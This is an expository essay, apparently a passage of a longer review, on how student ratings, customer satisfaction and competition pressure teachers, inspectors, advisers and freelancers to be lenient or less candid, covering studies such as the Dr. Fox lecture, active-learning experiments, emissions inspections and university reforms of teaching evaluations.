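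Denning and colleagues estimate that one year of such a teacher's grading costs the students a combined $213,872 in lifetime earnings, in present value. For a teacher with 100 students, that would be about $2,100 each. The researchers observed earnings only up to six years after students were due to finish high school, so most of the estimate is a projection.

Leniency at the pass mark, by contrast, had no effect on later test scores, made students less likely to repeat a year and raised high school graduation by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. It helped weaker students most, though it also reduced enrollment in bachelor's programs. Giving a student an accurate F may therefore do more harm than giving a generous D, because failing can keep the student from graduating.

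The students in this study were not randomly assigned to teachers, and lenient graders also tended to be less effective at raising test scores, so it is hard to separate the effects of lenient grading from those of weaker teaching. But Insler and colleagues studied randomly assigned students at the US Naval Academy and also found that teachers who gave higher grades tended to harm students' performance in later courses.

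One likely reason is that students work less when good grades come easily. In data from nearly 8,000 classes at the University of California, San Diego, students studied almost an hour less a week in classes where the expected grade was one point higher. Wellesley later made first-semester courses pass/fail, though teachers still recorded letter grades. *Making the (Letter) Grade*, by Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, found that these grades fell by 0.13 points.

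### New limits on A grades

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted to limit A grades in most undergraduate courses to 20% of students plus four, so a class of 10 can have six As and a class of 100 can have 24. The limit takes effect in fall 2027, but the dean of undergraduate education has urged teachers to follow it before then, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026).

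In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026) says she supported the limit because grades were losing their meaning. The share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses had risen from 30% to 66% in ten years.

Unlike Wellesley's policy, Harvard's limits As rather than the average grade, so a teacher can still give everyone else an A-minus. The limit can also make grades less accurate. If 15 students in a class of 20 do work that deserves an A, seven of them must get a lower grade. The editorial board of the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, makes a similar objection in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026). It argues that applying the same standard in every course doesn't require the same distribution of grades, especially in advanced courses that only very well-prepared students take.

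Not all universities have made the same decision. Yale's cap on As was still a proposal in November 2026, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026). Princeton adopted a 35% limit on A-range grades in 2004 but dropped it in 2014, after critics said it could hurt graduates competing with people from universities with more generous grading.

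Harvey Mansfield, a professor of government at Harvard, dealt with this problem by giving each student two grades. He privately told students the grade he thought their work deserved, and sent the registrar a higher one based on the Harvard average. His students heard his honest opinion without getting a lower grade on their transcripts, but employers saw only the inflated grade.

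## Experiments on delivery, charisma and felt learning

Teachers can also earn better ratings by lecturing in a livelier way. Researchers can't tell from university records whether students are rewarding the delivery or the content, because lively teachers may also know more and prepare better. In experiments, researchers can keep the content the same and change only the delivery, or test what students learned as well as ask them how the class went.

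### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly introduced a professional actor as Dr. Myron L. Fox, with an invented biography, and had him lecture on mathematical game theory in the education of physicians. Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, describes the lecture as an hour of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, followed by half an hour of discussion. The 55 listeners included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none realized it was nonsense.

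The 55 people came from three audiences, two of which had only 11 members. The study also had no control group that heard the same actor give a real lecture, or a dull speaker read the same nonsense, so it can't show how much the actor's charm added to his ratings.

The questionnaire was another weakness. Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, acknowledge that the original team neither asked listeners whether they had learned anything nor tested them. Its questions covered things such as whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject and used enough examples. A commenter in the online discussion *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* points out that people could honestly praise a lecture on these points without having understood it. One listener wrote that the speaker left out the last few phrases that would have tied his ideas together.

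Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new groups of students and asked them directly whether they had learned from it. Every group again rated the lecture highly. The students enjoyed it but did not believe they had learned from it, so they were less gullible than the original study suggests. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this study as the only replication and classes the result as mixed.

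### Varying content and delivery separately

Ware, one of the original researchers, had already run a better experiment with Williams. The same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, delivering each of three scripts once expressively, with enthusiasm, humor and warmth, and once flatly. The scripts contained 26, 14 and 4 substantive points, with unrelated stories and circular discussion filling the gaps in the last two. The researchers randomly divided 207 students at Southern Illinois University among the six videos. The students then rated the lecture and took a 26-question multiple-choice test.

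| Points in the lecture | Average rating, expressive | Average rating, flat | Average test score, expressive | Average test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

Students rated the lecture with the most content well above the other two when the actor spoke flatly. When he spoke expressively, the amount of content barely affected their ratings, although it did affect their test scores.

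However, expressive delivery also raised test scores. Students who saw the expressive 4-point lecture did as well as those who saw the flat 26-point one. If each question had four options and students guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, both groups learned about four points, and those who saw the expressive 26-point lecture learned about eight. A dean who chose between the two styles by these ratings would have picked the one that taught more, unless the livelier lectures only made students try harder on the test, which Ware and Williams could not rule out.

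Expressive delivery inflated ratings most, relative to test scores, when the lecture had little content. For the lecture covering 26 points, it raised ratings and test scores by about the same amount, 0.64 standard deviations. For the lecture covering 4 points, it raised ratings by about 1.5 standard deviations and test scores by less than 0.5.

Students in these experiments had little reason to care whether they learned, unlike students facing an exam. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes a 1976 version in which Williams and Ware told some students about the test before the lecture and others only afterwards. *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales* (Marsh and Ware, 1981) reanalyzed data from two of the studies and split the ratings into five topics. In the conditions most like a real classroom, expressive delivery raised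 only the ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while more content raised test scores and ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. When students had no incentive to learn, delivery mattered more than content for all five topics and for the test.

This is fairly good news for universities that ask about enthusiasm and knowledge separately. Combining the answers into one score loses much of the benefit, because a lecturer can then make up for thin content with enthusiasm.

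Style can also affect experts' judgments. Armstrong asked 32 management professors, most of whom had reviewed articles for journals, to judge the competence of research from short passages, some of which he had rewritten to be easier or harder to read while trying to keep the content the same. On a seven-point scale, the original passages averaged about 4.1 and the simplified ones about 3.3. Making two of the originals harder to read did not raise their ratings. The sample was small, but the result suggests that experts who answer plainly may seem less competent to colleagues, even though students like clear lectures.

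### Silent clips and fluent lecturers

In a 1993 study by Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal, strangers watched three silent ten-second clips of each of 13 university teachers and rated qualities such as confidence and warmth. These ratings correlated at 0.76 with the teachers' end-of-term ratings from their own students. Because the study included only 13 teachers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

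The strangers could not have been judging the teaching material, so something visible in the teachers' manner must have predicted the students' opinions. The students may still have responded to substance, because teachers who know their subject well may look more confident, and warm teachers may get more questions and explain more. The study compared the strangers' ratings with the students' and did not measure learning.

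In 2013, Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video of either a fluent lecturer or a less fluent one. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes the less fluent lecturer as avoiding eye contact, speaking unclearly and lacking flow. The fluent lecturer's students expected to remember more, but both groups remembered about the same amount. In 2016, Carpenter and other colleagues repeated the comparison with a longer lecture. Students again gave the fluent lecturer better ratings but didn't consistently score higher on the test. This time, though, they weren't more confident overall about how much they had learned. The effect of fluency on ratings therefore seems more consistent than its effect on students' sense of having learned.

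Ware and Williams found that better delivery raised test scores, while Carpenter found little or no gain. This may be because expressive lecturers hold students' attention better than merely fluent ones, but the experiments also used different lectures, tests and students.

### Active and passive physics classes

Deslauriers and colleagues compared two ways of teaching the same material in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the passive classes, an instructor gave a polished lecture and solved example problems while students copied the answers onto a handout. In the active classes, students tried the same problems in small groups while the instructor walked around helping them, and then received the same solutions.

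The researchers randomly assigned students to two groups in the twelfth week of the semester. One group had an active class on static equilibrium and then a passive class on fluids, while the other had a passive class on static equilibrium and then an active class on fluids. Each instructor taught one class of each kind. After each class, students said how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. The person who wrote the tests had not seen the teaching materials, and the instructors had not seen the tests. The team ran the experiment in two semesters, with 149 students in all.

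Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the passive ones, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile. But they felt they had learned less, by 0.56 standard deviations, which is equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to about the 29th. They also rated the teaching higher in the passive classes and were more likely to want all their physics classes taught that way.

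The researchers suggest that students took a smooth explanation as a sign that they were learning and their own struggle as a sign that they were not. In interviews with 17 students, 15 found the active classes disjointed and 14 described frustration or confusion. None complained about working in groups. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their learning somewhat more accurately, which fits the idea that beginners rely on cues such as fluency because they have little else to judge by.

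The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts part of this explanation. In *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they’re learning less!* (2023), he finds it more plausible that hard problems made students aware of how much they didn't know. That awareness is useful, especially for overconfident students. If he is right, students correctly noticed gaps in their knowledge but still misjudged which class had taught them more. Gelman suggests ending active classes with some straightforward practice so that students leave less discouraged.

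The tests came right after class, so they can't show which students would have remembered more at the end of the semester. The passive classes also had less interaction than the course's usual lectures.

Deslauriers and colleagues then tried telling students about the illusion. Near the start of another active physics course, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on the evidence for active learning and how fluency and the feeling of learning can mislead. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped them view it more favorably. The study had no comparison group that missed the talk, and students may come to like active learning anyway once they see their results. The surveys also don't show whether students became better at judging how much they had learned.

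### Later studies of active learning

Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students in Texas, reported in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*. It used nearly the same survey and also switched each student between methods. Students again learned more in the active class, by 0.27 standard deviations, but they also felt they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations. The effect on felt learning was as large as at Harvard but in the opposite direction.

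Boedeker and colleagues suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning, but their figures don't support this well. Students with above-average grades from the previous year gained almost nothing on the test from the active class (0.05 standard deviations), yet their sense of having learned rose by 0.48. Students with lower grades gained about 0.48 on the test, and their sense of having learned rose by 0.64. Both groups may just have enjoyed the active class more. The medical students discussed each question for only a minute or two before hearing the answer, so they probably struggled less than the Harvard students. They had also already taken courses that used teamwork.

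Results also vary in other studies. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. The study did not randomly assign students, so the courses may have differed in other ways. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to two versions of a workshop. The 39 students who answered the questionnaire showed more knowledge and confidence after the active version but did not rate it more highly.

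### Substance that raters miss and substance they dislike

People may give a misleading rating because they can't judge what they received, or because they judge it correctly but dislike it. The Harvard students seem to have had the first problem, since they did not know which class had taught them more. The second problem occurs when a student accepts that a low grade was fair but rates the teacher lower because of it.

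People may not recognize candid advice as good, or may resent it even when they do. A patient who believes that antibiotics cure colds can't tell that the doctor was right to refuse them. Another may agree that opioids are too risky and still resent going home in pain.

Where people can't judge substance, the remedy is better information. A doctor can explain why an antibiotic won't work. A university can add tests, expert observers or later ratings, as Kornell and Hausman, and Braga's team, proposed. Asking students whether they learned helps only if they can tell. Their answers exposed Dr. Fox's lecture as empty, but students in the Harvard experiment got it wrong.

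Information helps much less when people already know the advice was sound but still dislike it. An employer can instead give the overall rating less weight and have other professionals review the decision. It can also ask patients narrower questions, such as whether the doctor explained the reasons. The professional can make the experience less unpleasant without changing the advice, for example by refusing tactfully or following a hard class with easier practice.

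A university could test whether its students underrate effective but demanding teachers because they don't realize how much they learned or because they dislike the work. Before students fill in the evaluation forms, it could tell a random half of them how their class did on a common exam compared with other classes. If the informed half rated these teachers higher, that would mean students hadn't realized how much they learned. If both halves gave the same ratings, dislike of the work would be the likelier explanation.

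Employers can adopt any of these remedies without ignoring delivery, which can be part of doing the job well. In an earlier experiment that Ware and Williams cite, lecturers followed the same script but varied their gestures and tone, and listeners learned more from the livelier versions. The experiments described here tested teaching, but delivery probably matters at least as much in medicine, where patients have to understand instructions and follow them at home. The earlier research on patient experience found that patients are more likely to follow advice from doctors trained in communication.

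*Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, by Deslauriers and McCarty, compares a fluent lecture that teaches little to a treatment that only makes patients feel they are being cured. The comparison fits an unneeded antibiotic better than it fits a doctor's kindness, because relieving a frightened patient's distress is a benefit in itself. A doctor can comfort the patient about the illness and still refuse to prescribe the antibiotic.

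## Field studies of inspectors, advisers and rated workers

Outside a laboratory, researchers rarely know what a professional should have told a client, but some commercial services are an exception. A car either meets the emissions standard or doesn't, and a researcher who designs a client's investment portfolio knows what is wrong with it. Field studies of such services can show when professionals give the wrong answer, but they don't separate three pressures that could explain why.

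Repeat business rewards professionals for keeping customers. Commissions reward them for what customers buy, whether or not they like the advice, and satisfaction scores reward them for the ratings customers give. These incentives often encourage the same behavior, but not always. A patient with only one hospital nearby can't go elsewhere but can still give it a low rating. A broker can earn a commission by talking clients out of investments they were happy with.

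### Emissions tests in California and New York

Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied vehicle emissions inspections in California in the early 1990s, when most drivers needed a certificate every two years. They got it from private garages, service stations and car dealers. Inspectors had some discretion: they could warm up the engine to improve the exhaust reading, or be lenient when checking under the hood. Owners gain almost nothing themselves from cleaner exhaust, so they want to pass.

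Hubbard had already compared private inspections with state officials' random roadside tests and estimated that private inspectors' leniency cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. They were lenient even though a garage can sell repairs when a car fails. The exception was newer cars at dealerships, where the manufacturer's warranty paid for emissions repairs, so inspectors seem to have been lenient when a failure would have cost the owner money.

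To see whether leniency brought inspectors repeat business, Hubbard examined 7,519 cars tested at 29 firms in one part of Fresno in late 1992 and found 1990 test records for 2,704 of them. Of the cars that had passed at one of the 29 firms in 1990, 71.7% came back to the same firm, compared with 55.9% of those that had failed. Adjusted for prices and other differences between firms, the figures were 70% and 54%. All of these figures leave out owners who had gone to a firm outside the group, so the true return rates were lower.

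Owners who switched garages after a failed test seem more likely to have blamed the inspector than to have learned that their car needed a different kind of garage, since they chose much the same firms as owners who switched after passing. Motorists in Ely and Välimäki's model similarly turn away from a mechanic whose correct repair looks suspicious.

Owners also preferred firms that failed fewer cars overall. A failure rate 10 percentage points higher put off as many customers as a price $4.67 higher, when the average firm charged about $39. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a firm an average of $97.69 a month in test revenue, nearly half of it profit. These estimates are less certain than the return rates because firms that failed few cars may have attracted customers in other ways, such as free retests, and 29 firms were too few to show whether they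 did.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) tested whether competition for customers makes car inspection stations more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* used 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations had to compete in other ways. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year. Losing a customer could cost a station far more than the test fee, since most stations also did repairs.

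On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this small increase amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

A difference in the rules for older and newer cars suggests that pass rates were higher in busy areas because stations were cheating, not for innocent reasons. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes beforehand, but doing so also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after a lot of driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators not ready, while newer cars could pass with only one not ready. Erasing the codes therefore worked better on older cars. Each extra rival station raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 points and had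 almost no effect on the newer cars' rate.

Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as a city's or a university's, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates were about 0.8 points lower for each neighboring station, perhaps because city fleets wear out vehicles in ways the adjustments missed. This result makes the fleet comparison less convincing than the one between older and newer cars.

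Rival stations made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch. Rivals mattered most to first-year stations, which had few regular customers.

New York inspectors were paid almost entirely in hourly wages, yet those who changed jobs adopted the pass rates of their new station. Pressure on the business therefore seems to have influenced employees who had no bonus at stake. The same could happen in a hospital whose payments depend on satisfaction scores, even if it pays its doctors a flat salary.

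Neither study involved a satisfaction score. California's regulators even kept firms' failure rates from the public, so owners had to rely on their own experience and what they heard from others. The two studies show that professionals give in to customers who can leave if displeased. Hubbard expected this pressure to be weaker in health care, where patients find it harder to switch and are less suspicious of the experts they choose. A formal score could add some of that pressure, because it lets a displeased patient cost the hospital money without leaving.

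The lenient inspectors did little harm to their customers but harmed the people who breathed the exhaust. In ordinary car repair, where the customer would pay for any dishonesty, competition can make garages more honest. Rasch and Waibel (2015) used the German Automobile Association's nationwide checks of garages and found that more competition reduced overcharging, while garages with little concern for their reputation overcharged more. Competition seems to push garages toward whatever saves the customer money, which is sometimes an honest diagnosis.

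### Financial advisers and commissions

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained visitors with different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some visitors were chasing returns, or buying whatever had recently done well, a common mistake that suits advisers' financial interests. Others held stock in their employer, which tied their savings and salary to the same business, or held well-diversified index funds with very low fees. Advisers stood to earn more by changing these portfolios than by leaving them alone.

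The advisers generally failed to correct clients' mistakes, and often reinforced mistakes that made the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had diversified, low-fee portfolios.

In the visits with index funds, agreeing with the client would have been both welcome and correct, so an adviser who wanted a good rating had no reason to argue. These advisers were therefore not just trying to please, and fees explain their advice better. The visits by return chasers don't show whether advisers wanted to please the client or earn fees, because encouraging the client did both.

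In a statement to Congress, Schoar pointed out that many advisers earn their living from the fees their customers generate, and that honest advisers may struggle to compete for poorly informed clients with advisers who exaggerate what their products can do. This difficulty comes from having to win customers, so it could persist even if regulators banned commissions.

The audit therefore provides little evidence about satisfaction scores. Scores might have protected the clients with index funds, if those clients had given low ratings to advisers who argued with them. Scores would also have given advisers another reason to encourage the clients who chased returns.

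### Rating inflation in online labor markets

Online labor markets depend on formal ratings. Employers hire freelancers there for remote work such as programming or data entry, then rate them. In a study of how workers build reputations on these platforms, Cui notes that the ratings matter because they inform future employers.

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large platform where the average rating rose from 3.74 stars out of 5 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% over the years they studied. Average ratings also rose on four other platforms, including one for renting homes.

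Better work could explain some of the rise. To find out how much, the researchers trained a model to predict an employer's star rating from the written comment, using early comments, and applied it to later ones. The comments became more favorable, but more than half of the rise over six years came from employers giving more stars when they were equally satisfied. In a 2020 revision, Filippas and colleagues add that employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

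In April 2013, the platform also began asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and it hid the answer from the freelancer and other employers. About 15% of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not," while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not," 28.4% publicly gave the same freelancer four stars or more. Almost nobody praised a freelancer in private and gave a low rating in public. The platform later collected private ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. These fell over several months, while public ratings for the same contracts rose.

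An honest low rating mainly helps other employers who might hire the same freelancer, while the employer who gives it risks a complaint or the freelancer's refusal to work for them again. In a survey by the platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. Freelancers couldn't retaliate with a low rating, because the platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time. But some employers told the platform that they didn't want to harm the freelancer.

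In March 2015, the platform began showing employers each freelancer's average private rating, which helped to distinguish employers' fear of retaliation from their reluctance to harm freelancers. The platform updated the average only after five new ratings, so freelancers could rarely tell who had given which rating. Employers who feared only retaliation could have stayed honest, but the private ratings began to rise immediately, while the written comments changed little.

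On average, the gap between the actual ratings and those predicted from the comments grew by 0.13 points out of 10, or about 8% of a standard deviation. This increase is small, but the gap kept widening by about 0.01 points a month. The researchers projected that the average rating would reach the maximum in about seven years if this continued. In the 2022 version, Filippas and colleagues attribute the pressure to rate highly to raters' desire not to harm the person they rate.

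Their model shows why a bad rating still hurts a freelancer even when everyone knows that ratings are inflated. Suppose half of freelancers do 90% of their jobs well and the other half do 50% of theirs well. Employers see only whether a freelancer's last rating was good or bad, and pay according to the chance of success that rating implies.

| How employers rate bad work | Chance of success after a good rating | Chance of success after a bad rating | Difference |
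|---|---|---|---|
| All rate it honestly | 76% | 57% | 19 points |
| Almost all call it good | 70% | 57% | 13 points |

Rating inflation makes a good rating less impressive, but a bad one still identifies a job that went wrong. A bad rating lowers the freelancer's expected pay by 13 points. Employers who care about that loss, and get little satisfaction from being honest, will give a good rating instead. On a five-star scale, the threshold for a bad rating also rises. Four stars was above the platform's average in 2007 but well below it in 2016.

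This reluctance will spare a candid professional some low ratings from disappointed clients, but a one-star rating does more damage when everyone else gives five. Among 20 ratings that otherwise match the platform's average, a single one-star rating would have lowered a freelancer's score by 0.14 in 2007 and by 0.19 in 2016. The freelancer's rank would fall even further, because most scores are now close to the maximum. Patients answering an anonymous hospital survey probably feel less reluctant, since Filippas and colleagues expect rating inflation to be worst where the two sides deal with each other personally.

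None of these studies examined a bonus that an employer calculates from customer ratings. The freelancer study comes closest, because freelancers' future work depended on formal ratings and the platform made those ratings matter more from a known date. But Filippas and colleagues measured how employers changed their ratings, not how freelancers changed their conduct. After March 2015, a programmer who thought a client's plan wouldn't work may have become less willing to say so, and researchers could not have detected this from the ratings.

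Emissions testing would allow a more direct check. California's regulators have already sent undercover officials to stations with cars designed to fail. If a chain of garages introduced a bonus for customer ratings at randomly chosen branches, similar visits could show whether inspectors there began passing more of those cars.

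## Universities that limited student ratings in tenure and promotion

Since 2018, several North American universities have reduced the role of student ratings in tenure and promotion, mainly because of evidence that the ratings are biased and measure teaching poorly. They were also partly worried about standards. If teachers lower their standards to protect their ratings, this change should help them keep those standards.

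### The Ryerson arbitration

Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University, collected students' ratings of their teachers through its Faculty Course Survey. *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty* (Farr, 2018) reports that the faculty association had raised the survey in contract talks since 2003 and filed a grievance in 2009. The arbitrator William Kaplan settled the dispute in June 2018. According to *Student Opinion Surveys* (AUNBT, 2019), a digest from a faculty union in New Brunswick, both sides agreed that students' answers were a valuable source of information about their experience, but disagreed about whether the answers showed how well someone taught.

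The association relied on two experts from the University of California, Berkeley. Philip Stark, a statistician, objected to averaging the answers. A university may code "strongly disagree" as 1 and "agree" as 4, but Stark thought these numbers were only labels and that averaging them made no more sense than averaging postal codes. That comparison goes too far, since the answers have an order, but averages can hide how widely the answers vary. Richard Freishtat, who directed Berkeley's teaching center, reviewed evidence that a teacher's gender, race, accent, age and looks affect ratings.

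Kaplan concluded that the ratings were "imperfect at best and downright biased and unreliable at worst" as measures of teaching effectiveness. He listed students' expected grades among the influences on ratings and noted that teachers may adapt their teaching to get better results. The university contested little of the expert evidence, so Kaplan did not have to weigh it against the research that supports ratings.

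Toronto Metropolitan University's *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey* (2018) sets out the arbitrator's orders. The university could no longer use the survey to measure teaching effectiveness for tenure or promotion. It had to drop the question about whether the teacher was effective overall, replace the numerical scale with letters, and report how many students chose each answer instead of the average. It also had to train deans and committees to recognize bias in the ratings.

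Kaplan still allowed committees to consider the survey as evidence of students' experience, such as whether a teacher was available and gave timely feedback. The American Sociological Association overstated the ruling when it later wrote that Ryerson no longer used ratings for tenure or promotion. In practice, students' experience is hard to separate from teaching effectiveness. The university's guidance let committees use the survey to learn whether assignments and materials had improved students' understanding. That is close to asking students whether the teaching worked, which students in the Harvard physics experiment misjudged.

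By fall 2022, Toronto Metropolitan University had cut its student survey to five questions about how the course ran, such as whether the class met on time, according to its *Faculty/Course Survey (FCS) for Faculty Members in Fall 2022* (2022). Only the teacher now receives the results, according to the university's *Course Operations Survey (formerly Faculty/Course Survey)*. Teachers may add them to a tenure file, but committees may not penalize those who don't.

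### Changes in the United States

The American Sociological Association issued its statement in September 2019, and 24 other scholarly societies endorsed it, including the American Chemical Society and the American Political Science Association. The association recommended that universities ask students about their experiences, train the people who interpret the answers, report response rates and the full spread of answers, and combine ratings with other evidence. It advised against using ratings to compare teachers with one another or with a department average, but said universities could use them to follow one teacher's results over time.

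Three faculty committees at the University of Southern California (USC) called for changes to student course evaluations between 2013 and 2017. *Revising the Student Course Evaluation at USC* (Graddy and Clark, 2017) reports that reviewers mostly used only two of the form's many questions, the overall ratings of the instructor and the course. The provost, Michael Quick, banned ratings as a primary measure in tenure and promotion decisions, then clarified his position after hearing from faculty, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Colleges Are Getting Smarter About Student Evaluations* (2019). Higher Ed Dive reported that ratings would no longer play any part in these decisions, but USC told its faculty that schools could still use them as one of several measures of how well a teacher engages students.

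The University of Oregon's reform began partly with a concern about candor. According to SERC's *University of Oregon* (2025), faculty senate members pointed out in 2016–17 that students might give lower ratings to teachers who upheld academic integrity standards. The discussion then widened to include gender and racial bias. In fall 2019 the university replaced its numerical course evaluations with a survey that mostly collects written comments on specific teaching practices.

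The table compares the reasons behind these changes.

| Reason | Ryerson ruling | Sociologists' statement | USC | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak link to learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias by gender or ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low response rates | Partly | Partly | Yes | Not at first |
| Pressure on standards | Briefly | Hardly at all | From anecdotes | Yes, at the start |

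Fewer students replied as universities moved their surveys online, and response rates became a bigger concern. Kaplan ordered Ryerson to return to paper forms for teachers without tenure, except in online courses, until the two sides agreed on a substitute. Ryerson suspended paper forms in 2020. The University of Oregon was still trying to get more students to respond in spring 2025, when it tested a new incentive (University of Oregon, *A summary of news and events to support faculty success*, 2025).

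USC's academic senate circulated answers from the provost's office in *Teaching Evaluations Update* (Bar-Cohen, 2018). On standards, these mention only that many teachers sensed that ratings depended on how easy a class was. Ontario's federation of faculty associations was more direct in a 2019 report, which, according to AUNBT, warned that ratings could discourage teachers from taking on challenging subjects or trying new methods.

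### Oregon's own figures

Oregon also had evidence from its own courses. In an honors thesis, *Teaching, Learning, and Achievement*, Ancell and Wu (2017) analyzed ratings from 2010 to 2016 on seven questions, each with a five-point scale. When a class's average grade was one point higher, ratings were 0.18 to 0.32 points higher. Women's ratings were 0.02 to 0.06 points lower than men's, with the largest gap on the question about the instructor's overall quality.

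If higher grades caused the higher ratings, a woman could make up a 0.06-point gap in ratings by raising her average grade by about a fifth to a third of a point. Even a small bias could give a woman whose rating is close to a cutoff another reason to grade generously. But the thesis can't show that grades caused the difference, and the students had to guess each instructor's gender from the instructor's first name.

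Ancell and Wu also used the records of business and journalism students to check whether ratings predicted grades in the next course. Only the question about overall quality had a positive, statistically significant link with later grades. Ryerson and Oregon both dropped overall ratings, which may be the most informative as well as the most open to bias. The evidence that they are informative is weak, though, because Ancell and Wu put all seven questions into one model. Answers to such similar questions usually rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which question matters.

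### Experiments on bias

MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt (2015) tested for gender bias in an online course. A man and a woman each taught two sections, one under their own identity and one under the other's. Students gave lower ratings to the instructor they believed was a woman, whoever was really teaching. But only 43 students took part, and in a 2021 reanalysis, Uttl and Violo found that the bias disappeared when they left out three very dissatisfied students, all of whom believed their instructor was a woman.

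Boring, Ottoboni and Stark (2016) reanalyzed that experiment and studied a much larger set of ratings from a French university, where male instructors received higher average ratings in every subject. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but the gap in each individual subject was not. Ancell and Wu report p-values from 0.08 for history to 0.63 for political science. Stark was also one of the experts in the Ryerson case.

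The strongest of the three studies, Mengel, Sauermann and Zölitz (2019), used nearly 20,000 evaluations from a Dutch university that assigned students to instructors at random. Female instructors received lower ratings than male instructors, although their students earned similar grades and spent as much time studying. Male students' ratings accounted for most of the gap, which was larger in mathematical courses and for junior women.

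Other research found little or no difference between women's and men's ratings. A 2007 study by Zabaleta reported averages of 4.13 for women and 4.10 for men. Feldman's review of older studies found that most showed no gap and that the significant gaps more often favored women. These comparisons don't rule out bias, because women could receive equal ratings for better teaching. But they suggest that the size of any bias varies a good deal between universities, so a correction that suits one may be wrong for another.

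The evidence on ethnicity is less consistent. The American Sociological Association cites several studies in which Black and Asian teachers received lower ratings than white ones. Ancell and Wu found no such pattern at Oregon, but they inferred race from surnames and could not classify many people.

An experiment by Anderson and Smith (2005) is more directly relevant to candor. They showed students syllabuses for an imaginary course and varied the professor's gender, ethnicity and strictness. Students expected strict Latina professors to be less warm than equally strict Anglo women. If the same happens in real courses, some teachers are judged more harshly than others for the same high standards. However, the students were judging people they had never met, and warmth is only one part of a rating.

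### What replaced the ratings

Kaplan favored peer evaluation and a detailed dossier in which teachers document their work. USC let its schools choose from several peer-reviewed measures, including classroom visits and reviews of course materials, teachers' written reflections, and their assessments and grading. Reviews of assessments and grading seem most likely to protect candor, because colleagues who read the exams and marked papers can see whether a low grade was fair.

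Colleagues can also be too kind. At Oregon, some evaluators thought peer reviews read like "love letters" and rarely identified anything to improve. Teachers who review one another have some of the same reasons to be generous as the employers who inflated freelancers' ratings. Oregon responded with a standard form that includes prompts for specific examples. USC's teaching center designed forms for reviewers to record whether they saw particular practices, and recommended two independent reviews of each teacher. A checklist makes flattery harder, but reviewers who use one can still miss whether the course was demanding enough.

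USC and Oregon also made their student surveys more specific. The University of Oregon's *About the Student Experience Survey* lists topics that include the instructor's feedback and the clarity of assignment instructions and grading. A student with a low grade can truthfully answer that the grading was clear, though some resentment will probably affect the answers.

Some surveys now serve only as feedback. The University of Oregon surveys students partway through each course, and its *Revising UO's Teaching Evaluations* explains that only the instructor sees the results. A teacher can then find out that students are confused while there is still time to help them, without risking promotion. Instructors also write a short reflection at the end of the course, where a strict teacher can explain unpopular decisions.

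### What changed afterwards

In pilots of Oregon's new survey, students wrote 60% more comments, and most comments (61%) were positive. The share that were personal fell from 21% to 1.5%. The university measured this fall by comparing the same instructors teaching the same courses, so differences between teachers don't explain it.

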